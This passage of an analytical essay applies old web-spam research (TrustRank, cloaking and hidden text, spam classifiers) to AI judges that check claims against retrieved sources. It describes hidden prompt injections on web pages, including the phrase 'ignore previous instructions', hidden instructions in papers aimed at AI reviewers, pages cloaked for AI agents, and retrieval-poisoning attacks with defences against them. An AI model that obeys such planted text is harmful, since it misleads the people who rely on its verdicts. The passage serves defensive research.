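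Other spammers bought links. A bought link carries as much trust in the formula as one that a site's editor chose to include, though Google now penalises sites for buying links. Buying an expired domain can bring many links at once, because other sites often leave their old links in place after the owner stops renewing the address. A business can also pay a newspaper or university to host its pages, which then benefit from the publisher's reputation even though the publisher didn't write them.

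In 2005, Google, Yahoo and MSN Search agreed with makers of blogging software to support a label called "nofollow." A site adds it to a link to tell search engines not to count that link as a recommendation. This removed the ranking benefit of links in comments without deleting the comments. But Mishne, Carmel and Lempel reported at AIRWeb that many bloggers didn't intend to use the label, and that Yahoo's search blog, which had announced it, hadn't adopted it. Some bloggers disliked it because it also weakened legitimate links between blogs.

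Nofollow could protect link scores on sites that used it, but spammers still had little reason to stop. Their software posted comments automatically on many blogs, so each labelled link took almost no effort, and links on sites without nofollow still counted. Nofollow covers only links, so an AI judge would need a similar label for text, to distinguish what the publisher wrote from what strangers added.

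### Choosing the seeds

A few hundred seeds can't represent every subject. In *Topical TrustRank*, Wu, Goel and Davison showed that TrustRank favours subjects with many seeds. A page's score is the average of the scores it would get from each subject's seeds alone, weighted by the number of seeds in each subject. If there are ten times as many sports seeds as image-processing seeds, the sports score counts ten times as much. A spammer who tricks one sports site into linking to a spam page can then get that page ranked above a good page on image processing.

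To solve this, they calculated trust separately for each subject and added up the results with equal weight. They tested the method on about 350,000 Swiss sites, including 3,589 that a search company had identified as spam, using 20,005 seeds from a web directory with 20 subjects. They again divided the sites into 20 levels and counted the known spam sites in the top ten levels. PageRank left 90, ordinary TrustRank left 58, and the version with separate subjects left 42. A refined version, which used finer subjects and discarded the weaker half of the seeds, left 33. Dividing the seeds at random left 55 on average, so most of the improvement over TrustRank came from using real subjects.

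Equal weight also raises spam in small communities. Choosing thousands of seeds from a directory is less careful than checking 178 by hand, and Wu and colleagues found 95 of the known spam sites among their own seeds. A seed can also become spam later, for example if its owner lets the domain expire and a spammer buys it.

### Which sources language models favour

A language model may weigh sources by reputation even if nobody has given it a list of reputable ones. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested this by asking 12 models which of two news stories had higher journalistic standards, when the stories had the same meaning but were labelled with different outlets. It ran similar tests with research papers and online shops. The larger models clearly preferred some sources, and models with strong preferences mostly agreed with each other.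 A second model used to check the first may therefore share its bias instead of correcting it.

Some of these preferences are sensible. Models chose a paper labelled as coming from the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96 percent of the time when the subject was health, but only 19 percent when it was computer vision. Others are harder to defend. When the researchers had models choose among left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning articles on 3,855 real news events, most models favoured left-leaning and centrist outlets. Swapping the outlets' names between articles noticeably changed the models' choices. Telling the models not to favour any source made little difference, and sometimes increased the bias.

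That study used mostly small models from 2024 and 2025, and choosing a news article isn't the same as checking a fact. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) ran a test closer to what an AI judge does. They showed 13 open-weight models two tables that disagreed on one detail about an invented person, building or event, and asked which detail was right. Then they added a source to each table and measured how the probability of each answer changed. Eleven of the 13 models preferred government agencies and newspapers to private individuals and social media accounts. All the models tended to favour newspapers with higher circulation and accounts with more followers.

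The researchers had invented all of these sources, yet the models gave newspapers with names like "Melvidra News Press" more weight than a named person. This matters for planted text because anyone can put a newspaper's name and a large circulation figure on a page. Khan and colleagues found that models often treat similar-looking names and web addresses alike, and warned that impostors could exploit this by imitating real ones.

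Repeating a claim can lead a model to favor a less reputable source. When Schuster and colleagues showed the social media account's table twice, every model switched from the government's answer to the account's, even though the second copy added no new source. When they showed the table once and attributed it to two accounts, the models stayed with the government's answer. The models responded more to repeated text than to the number of sources. An instruction to consider credibility and ignore simple repetition helped, but usually not enough. Extra training combined with a similar instruction reduced the effect of repetition in one small model by up to 79 percent, while keeping at least 72.5 percent of its original source preference.

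The researchers also let the models answer that the question couldn't be settled, which was correct when neither table had a source. Eight of the 13 models gave that option a probability below 10 percent. An operator who wants a judge to abstain when sources conflict can't assume it will do so unprompted.

### Weighting sources in an AI judge

The most useful signals for a judge are hard to fake. Anyone can put a false name or follower count on a page. Links from a spammer's own pages were once expensive, but Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina observed in 2005 that falling prices for domains and hosting had made large link farms common. Getting a link from a trusted site usually takes money or deception, and imitating a real institution with a long record is harder still. It would therefore be safer to have ordinary software look up a page's actual web address in a maintained list than to let the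 language model infer reputation from the text.

Google appears to use links in a similar way. A US Department of Justice exhibit from the search case against Google describes PageRank as a signal of distance from a known good source, which is closer to TrustRank than to the original formula. PageRank is one input to a broader quality score. According to PPC Land's *Google court ruling reveals quality signals derived from webpage content*, Google's expert testified that most of the quality signal comes from the page itself. The exhibit also says that outsiders could easily reverse-engineer the score, because it is largely fixed and depends mostly on the site rather than the query. An AI judge with a fixed list of trusted sites would have the same weakness, since people could test which sites are on the list and try to publish there.

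Someone also has to choose what goes on the list. The TrustRank researchers preferred institutions, and their evaluator couldn't classify 43 of the 1,000 sampled sites, mainly East Asian ones without English translations. A team that builds a list for an AI judge may have similar blind spots. Without a list, the judge relies on preferences the model learned in training, which are harder to inspect. For example, Khan and colleagues couldn't explain the news rankings by how often an outlet's name appeared near the phrase "journalistic standards" in ten collections of training text. People can at least see what a published list favours and object to it.

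Reputation scores also work badly for unknown sources. More than 13 million of the 31 million AltaVista sites had no links from other sites, so TrustRank gave them all zero. In a second test, Wu and colleagues started from 194,000 seeds, but trust never reached about 80 percent of the 65 million pages. Gyöngyi and colleagues considered the zero scores tolerable because a search engine would rank pages without incoming links near the bottom anyway. The scores are a bigger problem for an AI judge, because one of those pages may hold the only evidence on an obscure claim, and that evidence could be a specialist's careful notes or planted text.

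A score of zero here means that nobody has vouched for the page, which may still be correct. Before developing TrustRank, the researchers considered a simpler scheme that gave every unchecked page a score of one half to show that nothing was known about it. A judge could make the same distinction by recording "unknown" separately from "untrusted." If only unknown sources support a claim, the judge could send the case to a person instead of approving or rejecting it.

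Even a good list fails when a trusted host publishes other people's work. The TrustRank evaluation left out 22 sites that hosted personal pages, because each had too many writers to be rated good or bad as a whole. Reddit, Wikipedia and newspapers that rent out sections pose the same problem for an AI judge.

AI search systems rely heavily on some of these hosts. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (2025) found that 200 domains received 32.6 percent of all citations. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), Wikipedia accounted for 15.2 percent of citations to the 25 most-cited domains, and government sites for 33 percent. Reddit was the most-cited source on Google's AI search in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026). These counts depend on what the search returned as well as what the model preferred, so they don't measure trust alone. Still, the public can write on two of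 the sites these systems cite most, Wikipedia and Reddit.

For sites like these, a judge needs to identify who wrote the page or passage. A court's ruling and a reader's comment about it deserve different weights, even at the same web address. A judge can use the site's reputation when the site's staff wrote or checked the text, and otherwise treat the author as unknown. It would also need to recheck its list regularly, because an expired domain keeps its address and links after the people who earned its reputation have gone.

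## Pages that show the checker something different

A list of trusted addresses helps a judge only if the judge receives the same text a person would see at those addresses. Two old spam techniques make the texts differ. Hidden text is in the page everyone downloads, but people can't see it. With cloaking, the site leaves the text out of the copy it sends to people.

People who visited a search spammer's page saw some version of it, but the user of an AI judge usually sees only the verdict. An auditor who opens every link the judge cited may find ordinary pages and conclude that the judge misread them, when the sites had actually shown it different content.

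### Text that people can't see

Google's spam policies prohibit hidden text, such as white words on a white background, text positioned off the screen, and letters with a font size of zero, if it is there solely to manipulate search engines. They allow other text that visitors don't see at first, including tabs that open with a click and descriptions meant only for screen readers, which read pages aloud to blind people. A program can easily work out that text is hidden, but not why someone hid it.

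Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses for hidden commands to AI systems, using phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", and reviewed the matches to remove tutorials and news stories. Including two smaller sources, they found about 15,400 instructions on 11,700 pages. About 70 percent were in parts of a page that browsers don't display, such as comments in the code.

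These instructions are rare. The main search found them on 285 of 24.8 million sites. Many weren't attempts to deceive anyone. Roughly 4,000 were meant to stop AI systems from using the content and 3,000 to detect bots, while 1,500 were meant to improve someone's reputation. But 540 pages on one site carried an instruction to treat the page as the authoritative source on its subject and trust no other, which is what a spammer would want an AI judge to do.

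The researchers then had 13 models summarise pages containing such instructions. Small models given plain text followed the instructions up to 8 percent of the time. When the input kept the page's structure, the rate fell to between 0.2 and 1.1 percent. In plain text, the model can't see that a sentence came from a comment in the code, which is a useful clue. A search for known phrases can't find hidden false statements that contain no command, so its counts don't measure hidden false evidence.

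### Hidden instructions to AI reviewers

The same trick appeared in academic publishing. In July 2025, the Japanese newspaper Nikkei reported finding hidden instructions in 17 research papers posted online before peer review. The text was white or extremely small, and typically asked for a positive review. One co-author defended the hidden text as a trap for lazy reviewers who used AI against the rules.

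The organisers of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) called the practice scientific misconduct, even though they had banned reviewers from using AI to write reviews. They compared it to offering a bribe to a reviewer who isn't supposed to take one. Among publishers, Elsevier banned AI in peer review, while Springer Nature allowed it for parts of the process. In 2026, ICML's organisers hid instructions of their own in the papers they sent out, to catch reviewers who used AI after agreeing not to. They rejected nearly 500 papers submitted by these reviewers.

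*CrackedPDFs* (2026) cites experiments in which hidden text of this kind changed the scores, decisions and written feedback that AI models gave to papers. This can happen because the software that extracts text from a PDF can pass on words that don't appear on the displayed page. An AI reviewer is also in a worse position than a judge that searches the web, because the author being judged wrote the main document it reads.

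### Comparing copies of a page

Detecting cloaking requires several copies of a page, while hidden text can be found in just one. In *Detecting Semantic Cloaking on the Web*, Wu and Davison describe an early automatic detector for cloaking. In their example, people see a page selling iPods, and the copy sent to the crawler also contains camera brands and phrases like "free travel."

Some differences are harmless or even helpful. Many sites left advertising links out of the copy they sent to the crawler, which made link scores more accurate because an advertising link isn't a recommendation. Wu and Davison therefore looked only for differences in meaning that were likely to deceive a ranking algorithm.

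Fetching a page once as a browser and once as a crawler isn't enough to show that a site treats crawlers differently, because legitimate pages also change between visits. A college's home page may feature a different professor each time, and one earlier study found that about 20 percent of pages changed on every visit. Wu and Davison fetched four copies of each page, alternating between browser and crawler. If the two browser copies differ from each other as much as they differ from the crawler copies, ordinary changes to the page probably explain the difference. If both crawler copies contain the same extra words and neither browser copy does, the site is probably treating crawlers differently.

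Fetching four copies of every page would use too many resources, so the detector started with two. It kept only pages where the crawler's copy contained more than three words that the browser's copy lacked. It then fetched two more copies of each of those pages, and a classifier made the final decision.

Wu and Davison tested the classifier on pages they had labelled by hand. Of the pages it flagged, 93 percent were cloaked, and it caught 85 percent of the cloaked pages. They then ran the detector on 4.4 million pages from a large web directory. The first step kept 8.3 percent of them. In a sample of 400 of those, 91.5 percent of the pages the classifier flagged were cloaked, and it caught 82.7 percent of the cloaked pages, not counting any the first step had dropped. Wu and Davison estimated that just over 1 percent of the directory's pages used this kind of cloaking.

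The extra copies were worth using. With only two copies, recall rose to 90 percent but precision fell to 77 percent, so 23 of every 100 flagged pages would have been wrongly flagged, compared with 8 or 9 with the extra copies.

The main weakness was that a site could detect Wu and Davison's program by checking its network address. The program identified itself as Googlebot, Google's crawler, but ran on a university network. A site that noticed this could send it the page it showed ordinary visitors.

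### How long cloaked pages lasted

By 2011 many cloakers were also deceiving the people who clicked. The crawler received a harmless page full of popular search terms, and visitors from the search results got a scam. Wang, Savage and Voelker (2011), in *Cloak and Dagger*, tracked this for five months on Google, Yahoo and Bing. They fetched each page both as a visitor arriving from a search and as Googlebot, and discarded the near-identical pairs. Next they compared the visitor's copy with the search result's snippet, which shows what the search engine received. Finally, they compared the two copies' structure, which changes less often than the text. They checked 317 flagged Google results and found that 29 were harmless.

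Cloaking was concentrated in lucrative searches. It affected about 1 percent of Google's top 100 results for trending topics in the first two months, but 9.4 percent of those for pharmaceutical searches. For "viagra 50mg canada," the figure was 61 percent.

Cloaked pages disappeared from the rankings much faster than they stopped cloaking. Nearly 40 percent of the cloaked results for trending topics left Google's top 100 within a day, compared with 20 percent of all results. Another 25 percent left over the following six days. Cloaked pharmaceutical results lasted longer, with 30 percent gone after two days. Google may have demoted some of these pages for reasons other than cloaking. More than 80 percent of the pages were still cloaking after a week, partly because many were on hacked sites whose owners hadn't noticed. An owner who typed in the address saw the normal page, and only visitors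 from a search engine saw the scam.

An auditor who repeats a judge's search the next day may never see the page that misled the judge. Saving the page's address helps only if the site sends the auditor the version the judge saw.

In one sample, more than half of the cloaked pages checked whether a visitor's IP address really belonged to Google. Wang and colleagues still caught them, because a scammer has to show the scam to people to make money. Someone trying to influence an AI judge doesn't need people to see the planted text. A site could send that text only to the judge, and send the same innocent page to an auditor's browser and to an imitation of the judge.

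### Cloaking for sale

*Cloak of Visibility* (Invernizzi, Thomas and colleagues, 2016) found that cloakers could buy the information they needed to recognise crawlers. The study examined ten cloaking packages priced from $167 to $13,188. One service charged $350 a year for a list of 54,166 IP addresses, mostly belonging to search engines' crawlers, and updated it twice a day. Another list covered more than 50 million addresses, including those of security companies and universities.

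The researchers responded by fetching each page with 11 combinations of browser and network, three of them on Google's network, and repeating each fetch three times. Their system compared the text, structure, screenshots, topics and network activity, and allowed for how much a page changed between visits by the same browser. They tested it on 75,079 popular sites and 19,867 storefronts from a study of counterfeit luxury goods. It was right 95.5 percent of the time, with a false positive rate of 0.9 percent, but it missed 18 percent of the storefronts. Some of those did not cloak at all, so the true miss rate was lower.

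Even with a false positive rate of 0.9 percent, more than half of the detector's alarms could be false when cloaking is rare. If 100 pages in 10,000 were cloaked, it would catch 82 of them and wrongly flag about 89 uncloaked pages. The detector is more useful where cloaking is common. In searches for luxury goods, it flagged 11.7 percent of Google's top 100 results.

### Pages made for AI agents

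In 2025 the security company SPLX showed that the same technique works on AI systems. According to CyberScoop, SPLX built a website for a fictional designer that showed people an ordinary professional biography but gave AI crawlers a version full of negative comments. The demonstration doesn't show how often this happens in practice.

In *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, Chen, Chen and Karray (2026) measured how often websites show AI agents a different page. In October 2026 they visited 4,705 popular sites under various names, including ChatGPT-User, which OpenAI's software uses when it opens a page for someone. They also fetched each page three times as an ordinary browser. They used two of these copies to measure how much the page changed by itself and the third to test their method, since any special treatment it detected there had to be a false alarm. A simple comparison of two copies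 gave false alarms on 7.2 percent of sites, almost as many as the 7.7 to 8.9 percent it flagged for AI agents. The researchers' method reduced false alarms to 0.9 percent and still found 97 percent of the differences they had planted on test pages.

ChatGPT-User got the same page as a browser on 74 percent of sites, a different page on 5 percent, and a refusal on 21 percent. An unknown bot also got a different page on 2.9 percent of sites, so most of the differences had little to do with AI. Only four sites included text addressed to AI systems in the pages they sent to AI agents but not in those they sent to browsers.

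Refusals are the bigger problem for AI judges. Popular sites refuse more often than obscure ones, where 8 to 11 percent refused the programs that AI companies use to open pages for their users. A judge that popular sites refuse may have to rely on less established ones. Judges should record a refusal separately from a search that found nothing, since a judge like VeriScore would otherwise label the claim "unsupported" in both cases.

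Refusals also make a judge harder to audit, because a site may block an auditor who imitates the judge but serve the judge itself. Anthropic's real fetcher, which sites can recognise by its address, received 77 percent of the pages that sites had refused to give the researchers' imitation of it.

One of the four sites was a news publisher that sent AI agents a bank's sponsored text, while browsers and the researchers' imitation of Google's crawler got the article without it. Chen and colleagues connect this to public reports about *TIME* magazine. *TIME* had begun making text-only copies of its pages for AI systems, according to Digiday's *Time has started serving ads to AI agents*, and started selling ads on them in July 2026. MarTech's *Time's AI-only ads may be marketing's next frontier* reports that The Register, a technology news site, confirmed the different treatment in its own tests.

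Perplexity, an AI search company that licenses *TIME*'s articles, called the adverts deceptive. In The Media Copilot's *What TIME learned from a month of selling ads to bots* (2026), the magazine's chief operating officer, Mark Howard, replied that they carry a "sponsored" label and that this is the most transparent way to present information to a crawler. The label helps an AI system if software keeps it when extracting the text. But it doesn't help a person who opens the article to check a judge's source and finds no advert there, so Perplexity has the better argument, at least for auditing.

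About 17 percent of the domains that Chen and colleagues reached publish a file called llms.txt, which describes the site for language models. On about 70 sites, the file includes instructions for models on how to describe the site, which of its pages to prefer over outside sources, or which of its products to recommend. These files are public, but few people would think to read them. Including these instructions raised the share of answers that followed them by 6.9 percentage points. Warning the models that retrieved text was untrusted barely reduced the effect, to 6.7 points.

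### Checking what the judge read

An operator can protect a judge from most hidden text by giving it only what a browser would display, but this would also remove some legitimate material, such as text in closed tabs and descriptions for screen readers. Paywalls complicate this further. Columbia Journalism Review found that some news sites leave an article's text where AI browsers can read it but people can't see it, while the *Wall Street Journal* and Bloomberg withhold the full text until a reader logs in. Google doesn't count a paywall as cloaking if its crawler gets the same content as a subscriber. A judge could mark invisible text instead of deleting it, and abstain if the verdict depends on it.

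Displaying the page doesn't solve cloaking, because the site may send the judge a version made just for it. The operator therefore needs to store exactly what the judge read, not just a list of links, along with the time and the name and address the judge used. Invernizzi and colleagues saved both the page's code and a screenshot at each fetch, which would let an auditor spot hidden text later. VeriScore never opens the pages, so its record should contain the snippets.

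A stored copy also removes the need to imitate the judge. The operator can fetch the page again with an ordinary browser, from an address unconnected to the judge, and look for text that appears only in the stored copy. Chen and colleagues recommend a similar check for AI search engines. The operator should do this soon after the verdict, and at least twice, to allow for ordinary changes to the page. If a judge checks 20 claims against ten pages each, the operator would have 200 pages to refetch, so it makes sense to start with the ones that decided the verdict.

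Readers' browsers could help detect pages that show the judge something different. Invernizzi and colleagues proposed that search engines attach a short digest of the crawler's copy to each link, so that a browser could warn its user if the page it received was very different. A judge could attach a similar digest to each source it cites. News pages would cause false alarms, because they often change between the judge's visit and the reader's.

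Comparing text also misses changes to images, and regional versions of a page can look like cloaking. If a site shows everyone the same false statement, the copies will match and the comparison won't reveal it.

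## Detecting spam from its features

When comparing copies of a page doesn't help, a detector has to work from the page itself. Search companies had some success with this because spammers made pages in bulk with software, which left patterns that pages written by people seldom have.

### Outliers

Around 2003, the Microsoft researchers Fetterly, Manasse and Najork were studying how web pages change over time when they came across many machine-made spam pages on a handful of German servers. *Spam, Damn Spam, and Statistics*, their 2004 paper, proposed a way to find such pages without understanding their text. It examined how widely pages vary in their links, their content and how much they change, and found that pages at the extremes were very likely to be spam.

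Spam sites tended to have long host names full of dashes, dots and digits. The pages on a spam site often had nearly the same number of words, as one would expect from a program filling in a template. Their text also changed a lot between visits, because some servers built a new page for each visitor.

Software had assembled the German pages from grammatical sentences in a large collection, so looking for bad writing wouldn't have caught them. A follow-up paper, *Detecting Phrase-Level Duplication on the World Wide Web* (Fetterly, Manasse and Najork, 2005), looked instead for runs of words that also appeared on many other pages.

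### Combining many weak clues

Ntoulas, Najork and colleagues (2006), in *Detecting Spam Web Pages through Content Analysis*, tested how well spam pages could be detected from their own content. They hand-labelled 17,168 random English pages from an August 2004 crawl by Microsoft's search engine and judged 2,364 of them, or 13.8 percent, to be spam. The crawler had already discarded some spam, so the true share was probably higher.

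Most of the features were simple. Pages with 24 or more words in the title were more likely to be spam than not, but only 1.2 percent of pages had titles that long. Spammers also ran words together, as in "freemp3," to catch searches typed without spaces. Half of the pages whose words averaged eight letters were spam, as was every sampled page whose words averaged ten.

The best single clue that a page was spam was how much it shrank when compressed. Compression replaces repeated text with a short reference to its first appearance, so repetitive pages shrink more than others. A typical page shrank to about half its size, but of the pages that shrank to a quarter or less, 70 percent were spam.

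Another feature measured how ordinary a page's phrases were. The researchers counted every run of three words in the whole collection and gave each page the score

−(1/k) × Σ log P

where k is the number of three-word runs on the page and P is each run's share of all the runs in the collection. A high score means that the page is full of rare phrases. Spam was more common at both ends of the scale, probably because repetitive pages score low and random strings of words score high. Perplexity filters, which failed in the Cornell Tech study of deep-research agents, work on a similar principle.

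No single feature detected spam well enough on its own. Using compression alone, the researchers found 660 of the 2,364 spam pages and wrongly flagged 364 legitimate ones. They then trained a decision tree, which sorts pages by applying a series of tests to their features. It found 1,940 spam pages with the same number of false alarms. Their best version combined ten trees by weighted vote, with each tree trained to concentrate on pages that earlier trees had got wrong. It found 2,037 spam pages, or 86.2 percent, and made 526 errors in all, counting both missed spam and false alarms.

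### False alarms when spam is rare

Of those 526 errors, 327 were spam pages that the classifier missed and 199 were legitimate pages that it flagged. There were 14,804 legitimate pages, so the false positive rate was about 1.3 percent. Of the 2,236 pages the classifier flagged, 2,037 were spam, so its precision was 91 percent.

That precision holds only where spam is as common as it was in the sample. If r is the share of spam that a detector finds, f is its false positive rate, and b is the share of pages that are spam, then

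precision = rb / (rb + f(1 − b))

Suppose only 1 percent of pages are spam. In a sample of 10,000 pages, the classifier would find 86 of the 100 spam pages and wrongly flag about 133 of the 9,900 legitimate ones, so precision would fall to 39 percent. If only one page in a thousand were spam, precision would be about 6 percent. To get back to 90 percent precision when 1 percent of pages are spam, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.1 percent.

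An AI judge will often be in this position, since most pages it retrieves are probably not planted. A search engine that wrongly drops one page about a popular subject still has plenty of others to show, but a judge that drops the only good page about an obscure claim may reach the wrong verdict. The judge would usually do better to give a flagged page less weight, or to send the case to a person when the verdict depends on that page.

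### What filtering did for search results

Catching spam is useful only if it improves the search results. *Efficient and Effective Spam Filtering and Re-ranking for Large Web Datasets* (Cormack, Smucker and Clarke, 2010) measured whether it did on ClueWeb09, a collection of about a billion pages crawled in early 2009. Research teams had used the collection in TREC, an evaluation programme for search systems, and many of their results were surprisingly bad.

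Cormack and his co-authors came from two of those teams, which had used different search methods. Each team checked a random sample of its own top-ten results for spam. In results from the full English collection of 500 million pages, one team found that 81 percent were spam and the other found 63 percent. For a subset of 50 million pages, the figures were 64 and 46 percent. Their definition of spam was broad and included junk pages that were not necessarily meant to deceive.

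The larger collection included everything in the smaller one but gave worse results. Across all the systems submitted, an average of 38 percent of the top ten results were relevant with the smaller collection and 25 percent with the larger one. One team used the same search engine and settings on both, and its score fell from 52 to 16 percent. Giving an AI judge more of the web to search could likewise give it less relevant evidence.

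The researchers then built a filter like those used for email spam. It scored all 500 million English pages in about 48 hours on an ordinary computer. They trained one version on old labels for British websites and another on pages they labelled themselves in about two and a half hours.

A third version needed no hand labelling. The researchers took 1,000 popular searches from 2008, starting with "britney spears," and labelled the top ten results for each as spam without checking them. As examples of non-spam, they used 10,000 pages listed in a web directory. Some of these labels must have been wrong, but popular searches attracted so much spam that the method still worked. Combining the versions worked better than using any one of them alone.

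Filtering out spam significantly improved the top ten results of nearly every system submitted to TREC. Some simple search methods went from among the worst to among the best. Developers can test a filter for an AI judge similarly, by checking whether it makes the judge's verdicts more accurate. They can't assume the TREC improvement will carry over, because assessors rated pages for relevance, and a relevant page can still be false.

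Google Search now uses an AI-based spam detection system called SpamBrain. Google also uses spam reports from the public to improve its detection systems. In its own public reports, Google has mainly described how much more spam it caught than in earlier years. That number can go up because detection improved or because there was more spam to catch, and outsiders can't tell from it how many legitimate sites the system flagged by mistake.

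### Why detectors get worse with age

Ntoulas and colleagues trained and tested their classifier on pages from the same crawl, holding out a tenth of the sample each time. The results show how well it handled spam from August 2004, but not how it would handle spam a year later. They expected its performance to decline. One of their features was the share of a page's words that were among the most common in English, and they pointed out that a spammer could raise this share by adding common words to a meaningless page. But they thought it would be hard to fool all the features at once.

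That view was reasonable when much spam consisted of random or repeated words. It is much less reasonable now that language models write sentences of ordinary length, with ordinary words and little repetition. A spammer who uses one avoids most of the old clues without knowing about them.

The old clues still work for detecting old kinds of spam. In *Scoring Without the Engine* (2026), a simple count of repeated words perfectly separated heavily stuffed pages from clean ones, and a check for near-duplicate text scored 0.988 out of 1. These checks use so few resources that an operator may as well keep them.

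Fluent text is much harder to filter. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) tested the filters AI developers use to clean training data. One set of filters let through 93.6 percent of the machine-made code from a project called Poison Fountain, compared with 95.0 percent of ordinary code from GitHub. Checking for references to missing software libraries wouldn't have helped, since these appeared in 3 percent of the Poison Fountain code and 10 percent of a standard collection of real code. By contrast, a tool called Iocaine produced pages with only titles, metadata and links, and one filter accepted 36.3 percent of them, compared with 98.3 percent of real web text. Filters trained to recognise good writing sometimes scored generated text higher than real text.

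Labels also take time to collect. The pages in the Ntoulas study were already 21 months old when the study was published. *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content* (2026) found that posts written by larger models are harder to detect, and concluded that developers must keep retraining detectors on text from the newest models. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google's SAFE uses 4 AI agents to investigate YouTube slop networks* that Google researchers use the term "synthetic gap" for the delay between a new way of generating spam and a working defence against it.

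Labelling planted text is even slower than labelling spam. One of Cormack's teams labelled 756 pages in 2 hours and 20 minutes, about 11 seconds each, because a person can recognise most junk at a glance. To label a well-written page as false, someone has to research the subject.

### Looking at who published it

Google's recent research avoids part of this problem by judging groups of accounts. *Scalable Detection of Adversarial Synthetic Slop and Coordinated Media Abuse* (Mathur, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for a video platform where spammers use AI to make many variations of the same video. A search for duplicates misses these videos because no two match.

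The system first looks for accounts that one person or program probably controls, using technical data and the timing of their activity. A language model then summarises each channel's videos, noting signs such as repeated storylines and unusually fast uploading, and a second model decides whether the channel breaks the rules. The system acts automatically on confident decisions and sends the rest to people. The 2004 study looked for similar signs of mass production, which it found easier to see across a whole site than on one page.

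For AI-narrated stories, 95 percent of the channels the system marked as violations were correctly marked, and it found 83 percent of all violations. For sexual content, precision was also 95 percent, but it found only 68 percent of violations. It was less reliable at clearing channels in a category of shocking or gory videos that raise child safety concerns. Only 72 percent of the channels it would have cleared there should have been approved.

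The paper calls the false positive rate "extremely low" without giving a number, and reports that fewer than 1 percent of decisions were overturned. Another version of the abstract, by Liu, Tan and Liu (2026), gives a rate below 0.05 percent in a test with 16,250 candidate channels. If the Ntoulas classifier had a false positive rate that low, its precision would be about 95 percent even if only 1 percent of pages were spam. A third version, by Liu, Orten and colleagues (2026), reports that the system is already in use and credits it with closing 130,000 channels in six months.

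Mathur and colleagues had too few labelled examples to test the system properly on videos from the newest generators, such as Sora and Kling. They expect to adapt it quickly because their training method needs far fewer labels than usual. They also make the model's decisions expire after a time, which would be sensible for any list of blocked sites that an AI judge uses.

Google has a related system called SAFE, which is not the fact-checking judge of the same name. *The Synthetic Gap* (Jalali, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a way to automate investigations that people now do by hand. Some trade press suggested that SAFE was part of Google's September 2026 search spam update, but Rijo found that the paper contains no test results and never mentions Google Search.

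An AI judge can't use most of these methods because it receives only a handful of pages, without the accounts, devices and upload times behind them. Its operator could still check many searches for sites that repeatedly appear together and make similar claims. For better protection, the judge depends on the search engine or platform to remove coordinated spam before the pages are retrieved.

### Filters for planted text

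Some newer defences are meant for AI systems that retrieve documents. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested 13 published ways of planting text against seven of these defences. Their test system gave GPT-4o-mini the five documents most similar to each question.

The table shows results on one set of questions. The first two columns of figures are for PoisonedRAG, a method that plants several documents supporting the same wrong answer. The last column is for a method whose planted text was never retrieved without a defence, so it gives a rough idea of how much each defence worsens the results when there is no attack.

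| Defence | Gave the planted answer | Correct with PoisonedRAG | Correct where planting had failed anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 27% | 99% |
| Perplexity filter | 60% | 27% | 96% |
| Embedding-size filter | 61% | 27% | 96% |
| Paraphrasing | 62% | 25% | 69% |
| InstructRAG | 57% | 39% | 98% |
| AstuteRAG | 58% | 39% | 95% |
| RobustRAG | 31% | 43% | 84% |
| TrustRAG | 5% | 68% | 82% |

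The two pure filters had almost no effect. TrustRAG, which combines filtering with changes to how the model uses the documents, stopped most of the planted answers. But it also reduced accuracy from 99 to 82 percent in the last column, which is hard to justify if planted text is rare. InstructRAG barely reduced accuracy in that column. It did little against PoisonedRAG but worked well against text meant to make the system refuse to answer.

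Adding good documents helped more than any of the filters. When the collection contained many more texts with the correct answer, the undefended system gave PoisonedRAG's answer 3 percent of the time and the correct answer 89 percent of the time. This won't help in a data void, where the good documents don't exist.

Another recent detector, TRACE, does not reliably distinguish planted agreement from honest agreement. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. TRACE finds the words in each retrieved document that most influence the model's answer, and raises an alarm if the same words keep turning up across the documents. At a balanced setting, it caught 88 percent of the poisoned document sets and wrongly flagged 13 percent of the clean ones. When at least three honest documents supported the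 correct answer, it wrongly flagged 39 percent, though that test had only 17 questions.

If 1 percent of searches returned planted text, TRACE would raise about 15 false alarms for every real one. Its developers acknowledge this and recommend using TRACE only to choose cases for a closer look. Even that use could be awkward for an AI judge, because agreement among several sources is usually a good reason to accept a claim.

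### Whether the spammer knew about the detector

A detector that works on existing spam may fail once spammers learn what it measures, and few of these studies tested for that. The 2025 benchmark used planting methods that other researchers had already published, so nobody had written the text specifically to get past TrustRAG. Chen and colleagues tested TRACE only on PoisonedRAG, which planted five documents for each question. They state that their tests do not cover a single planted document, and may not cover documents that each word the same false answer differently.

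*SlopShape* (2026) describes a detector for AI-written commercial blog posts that looks at how a post is organised instead of which words it uses. A word-based detector was almost perfect on unedited posts but became unreliable after rewording, while the structural detector's performance barely changed. This is good evidence that the structural detector works against spammers who reword posts, but the study doesn't cover spammers who know about the structural clues and rearrange their posts. An AI-written post can also be accurate, so a judge shouldn't reject a page just because a detector like this flags it.

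*Scoring Without the Engine* includes a more demanding test of its content score, using kinds of spam that the researchers hadn't used to set the score, such as added links and keywords scattered through the text. The score did no better than guessing. The paper concludes that the score is hard for a page's author to inflate but shouldn't be called a spam detector. Most papers on detectors would be more useful with a test like this.

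Knowing how a system works can help a spammer a lot. In tests by Nie and colleagues, text written with chunking and reranking in mind usually got past both. Before relying on a detector, an operator could explain it fully to a separate team, have them write new test documents, and measure how many of these it catches and how many honest pages it flags at the same setting.

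## Turning several sources into one verdict

Detectors that screen one document at a time miss some well-written falsehoods. A judge can still catch these if its other documents contradict them, but it then needs a rule for turning several documents into one verdict. The obvious rule is to follow the majority, which works well only if the documents got their information from different places.

### When agreement is evidence

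Suppose a judge has five sources, each wrong with probability 0.2. They make their mistakes independently, and any that are wrong give the same wrong answer. The majority is wrong when at least three sources are:

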